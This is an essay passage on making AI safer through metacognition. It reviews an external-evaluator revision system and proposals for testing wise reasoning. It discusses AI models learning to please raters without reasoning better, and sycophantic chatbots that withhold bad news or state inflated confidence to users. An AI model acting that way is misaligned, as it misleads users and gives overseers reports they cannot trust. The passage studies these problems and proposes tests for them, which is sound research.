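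The system first gives a model safety rules relevant to the request, and the model writes an answer. An evaluator then scores the answer from 1 to 5, considering the points of view of everyone affected, the likely consequences and the applicable norms. If the score is below 5, the model gets feedback and revises the answer, up to twice. During development, the system also turned successful corrections into new rules.

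Every answer that scored below 5 counted as unsafe. Across 14 models, the rate of unsafe answers was 57.8% without the system, 11.6% with the rules alone, and 4.4% after up to two revisions. The test requests involved scenarios and risks that had not been used to develop the rules. The system also helped on three other collections of risky requests. On the one most like the first, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers fell from 38.5% to 15.0% with the rules and 7.0% after revision.

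The figures for revision are partly circular, because the same evaluator decided when an answer was good enough and whether it counted as safe. Independent checks give better evidence. Two AI judges that played no part in the system confirmed the improvement for three of the models. One of them, using a general safety standard, rated 72.3% of answers unsafe without the system, 8.7% with the rules and 4.3% after revision. In 900 comparisons for safety, human raters preferred the system's answer in 774 and the original in only 18. The models became slightly less helpful, but on ordinary educational and financial tasks the rules reduced their performance by only about 1%.

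Much of the benefit came from the rules, though revision also helped. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 83.4% of the time by default, 13.5% with the rules but no revision, and 30.6% with revision but no rules. The evaluator was a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, so the models that wrote the answers were not monitoring themselves. Shan and colleagues call the whole system metacognitive, which is reasonable if the evaluator counts as part of it.

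The evaluator's strategies include perspective-taking, so this is some of the best available evidence that a perspectival skill can make AI safer. But human experts supplied many of the evaluator's rules, and its instructions were to look for harm. The same procedure could help a swindler improve his letters if the instructions were to look for anything that might make a victim suspicious. Developers can control those instructions if they run the evaluator separately, which is an advantage over teaching the model to judge its own answers by standards nobody can inspect.

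### Scoring wise reasoning

Faithfulness scores and unsafe-answer rates don't measure whether a model reasons wisely about problems such as Willa's. Liu and colleagues describe a benchmark, AwareXtend, that covers awareness of emotions, cultures and perspectives, but it uses multiple-choice questions, so a model could choose the right option for a bad reason. Johnson and colleagues want tests to assess the reasoning as well as the decision, and to include as much context as a real situation would.

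One proposal is to start with the tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. A participant reads about a social dilemma and reflects on what should happen next, and human raters score the reflection on criteria set in advance. Researchers would give models new and more detailed dilemmas, since the published ones may be in the models' training data. They would also include decisions that AI agents may face, such as whether to carry out a request that some people consider unethical. Other models could score the responses if their scores agreed with those of human raters.

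The main worry is that a model could learn what raters reward without learning to reason better. Suppose Willa asks two models for advice because her son hasn't repaid a loan from his sister. One model writes that it may not know the whole story and that each child will see the matter differently, then recommends a compromise. The other asks whether the son can afford to repay the loan, and recommends that he do so if he can. Raters looking for humility and perspective-seeking might prefer the first response, even if neither consideration affected its advice. If developers used these ratings as rewards, they would probably get more reflections that mention every skill being scored.

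Researchers could test for this by changing one fact in the dilemma. In one version the son has lost his job, and in another he has just bought an expensive car. A model that really considers both children's interests should usually give different advice in the two cases. If it recommends the same compromise each time, its remarks about perspective probably didn't influence its advice. This is the same method as swapping the order of two job applications to see whether an explanation is faithful. Some pairs should differ only in irrelevant details, such as the children's names, so that a model cannot do well by changing its advice every time.

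Agreement between raters doesn't solve the problem, because people and models may both overrate prose that sounds thoughtful. When Shan and colleagues compared their evaluator with human labels on 6,202 answers, it flagged 1,275 that people had marked as safe. Independent reviewers checked 255 of these and agreed with the evaluator 93.3% of the time. When a model and human raters disagree, the raters may therefore be wrong, which makes it harder to detect when a model has learned to exploit raters' weaknesses.

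Johnson and colleagues conclude that no advance test can replace real-world experience with a system. It takes longer to learn from experience whether a system is wise than whether it knows trivia. Willa may not find out for years whether her advice was good for her children, and she will never know what would have happened if she had said something else.

### When training rewards pleasing the user

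Better metacognition may also do little to reduce sycophancy. Suppose a user shows a chatbot his plan for a restaurant, and the chatbot estimates that the restaurant has a 20% chance of succeeding. If raters preferred encouraging answers during training, the chatbot has learned to encourage users. Estimating the restaurant's prospects or its own reliability more accurately would not by itself change that behavior.

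One reply is that the most valuable uses of AI will increasingly be systems that do people's work, where correct answers matter more than pleasing anyone. Developers would then have a commercial reason to improve metacognition. Many of the skills involved are also fairly general. An agent that learns to work out what a programming task requires, and to check whether it has enough evidence to proceed, could do the same when recommending a restaurant or assessing a scientific controversy. The benefits could therefore spread to subjects where mistakes are harder to detect.

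This reply is plausible for the ability to judge an answer, but less so for the willingness to tell the user about its flaws. Developers will probably keep training models on a mix of tasks, including some that reward pleasing people. A model could learn to judge plans accurately from programming tasks and still learn from conversations to withhold bad news. The gains may also depend on what the training rewards. Rewarding only successful programs would teach a model to find its mistakes, while rewarding faithful reports would also teach it to disclose its doubts.

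The experiments by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because models trained to report uncertainty faithfully on trivia also did so on very different subjects. But they did not test whether this holds when the user hopes for a particular answer. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same restaurant plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. In each case, they would estimate the model's internal confidence in the plan by asking for many independent assessments, then compare it with the confidence the model states to the user. If only its stated confidence is higher when the plan is the user's own, the training has not removed sycophancy. If its internal confidence is higher too, the problem is worse, because the model would be faithfully reporting a judgement that sycophancy had already distorted.
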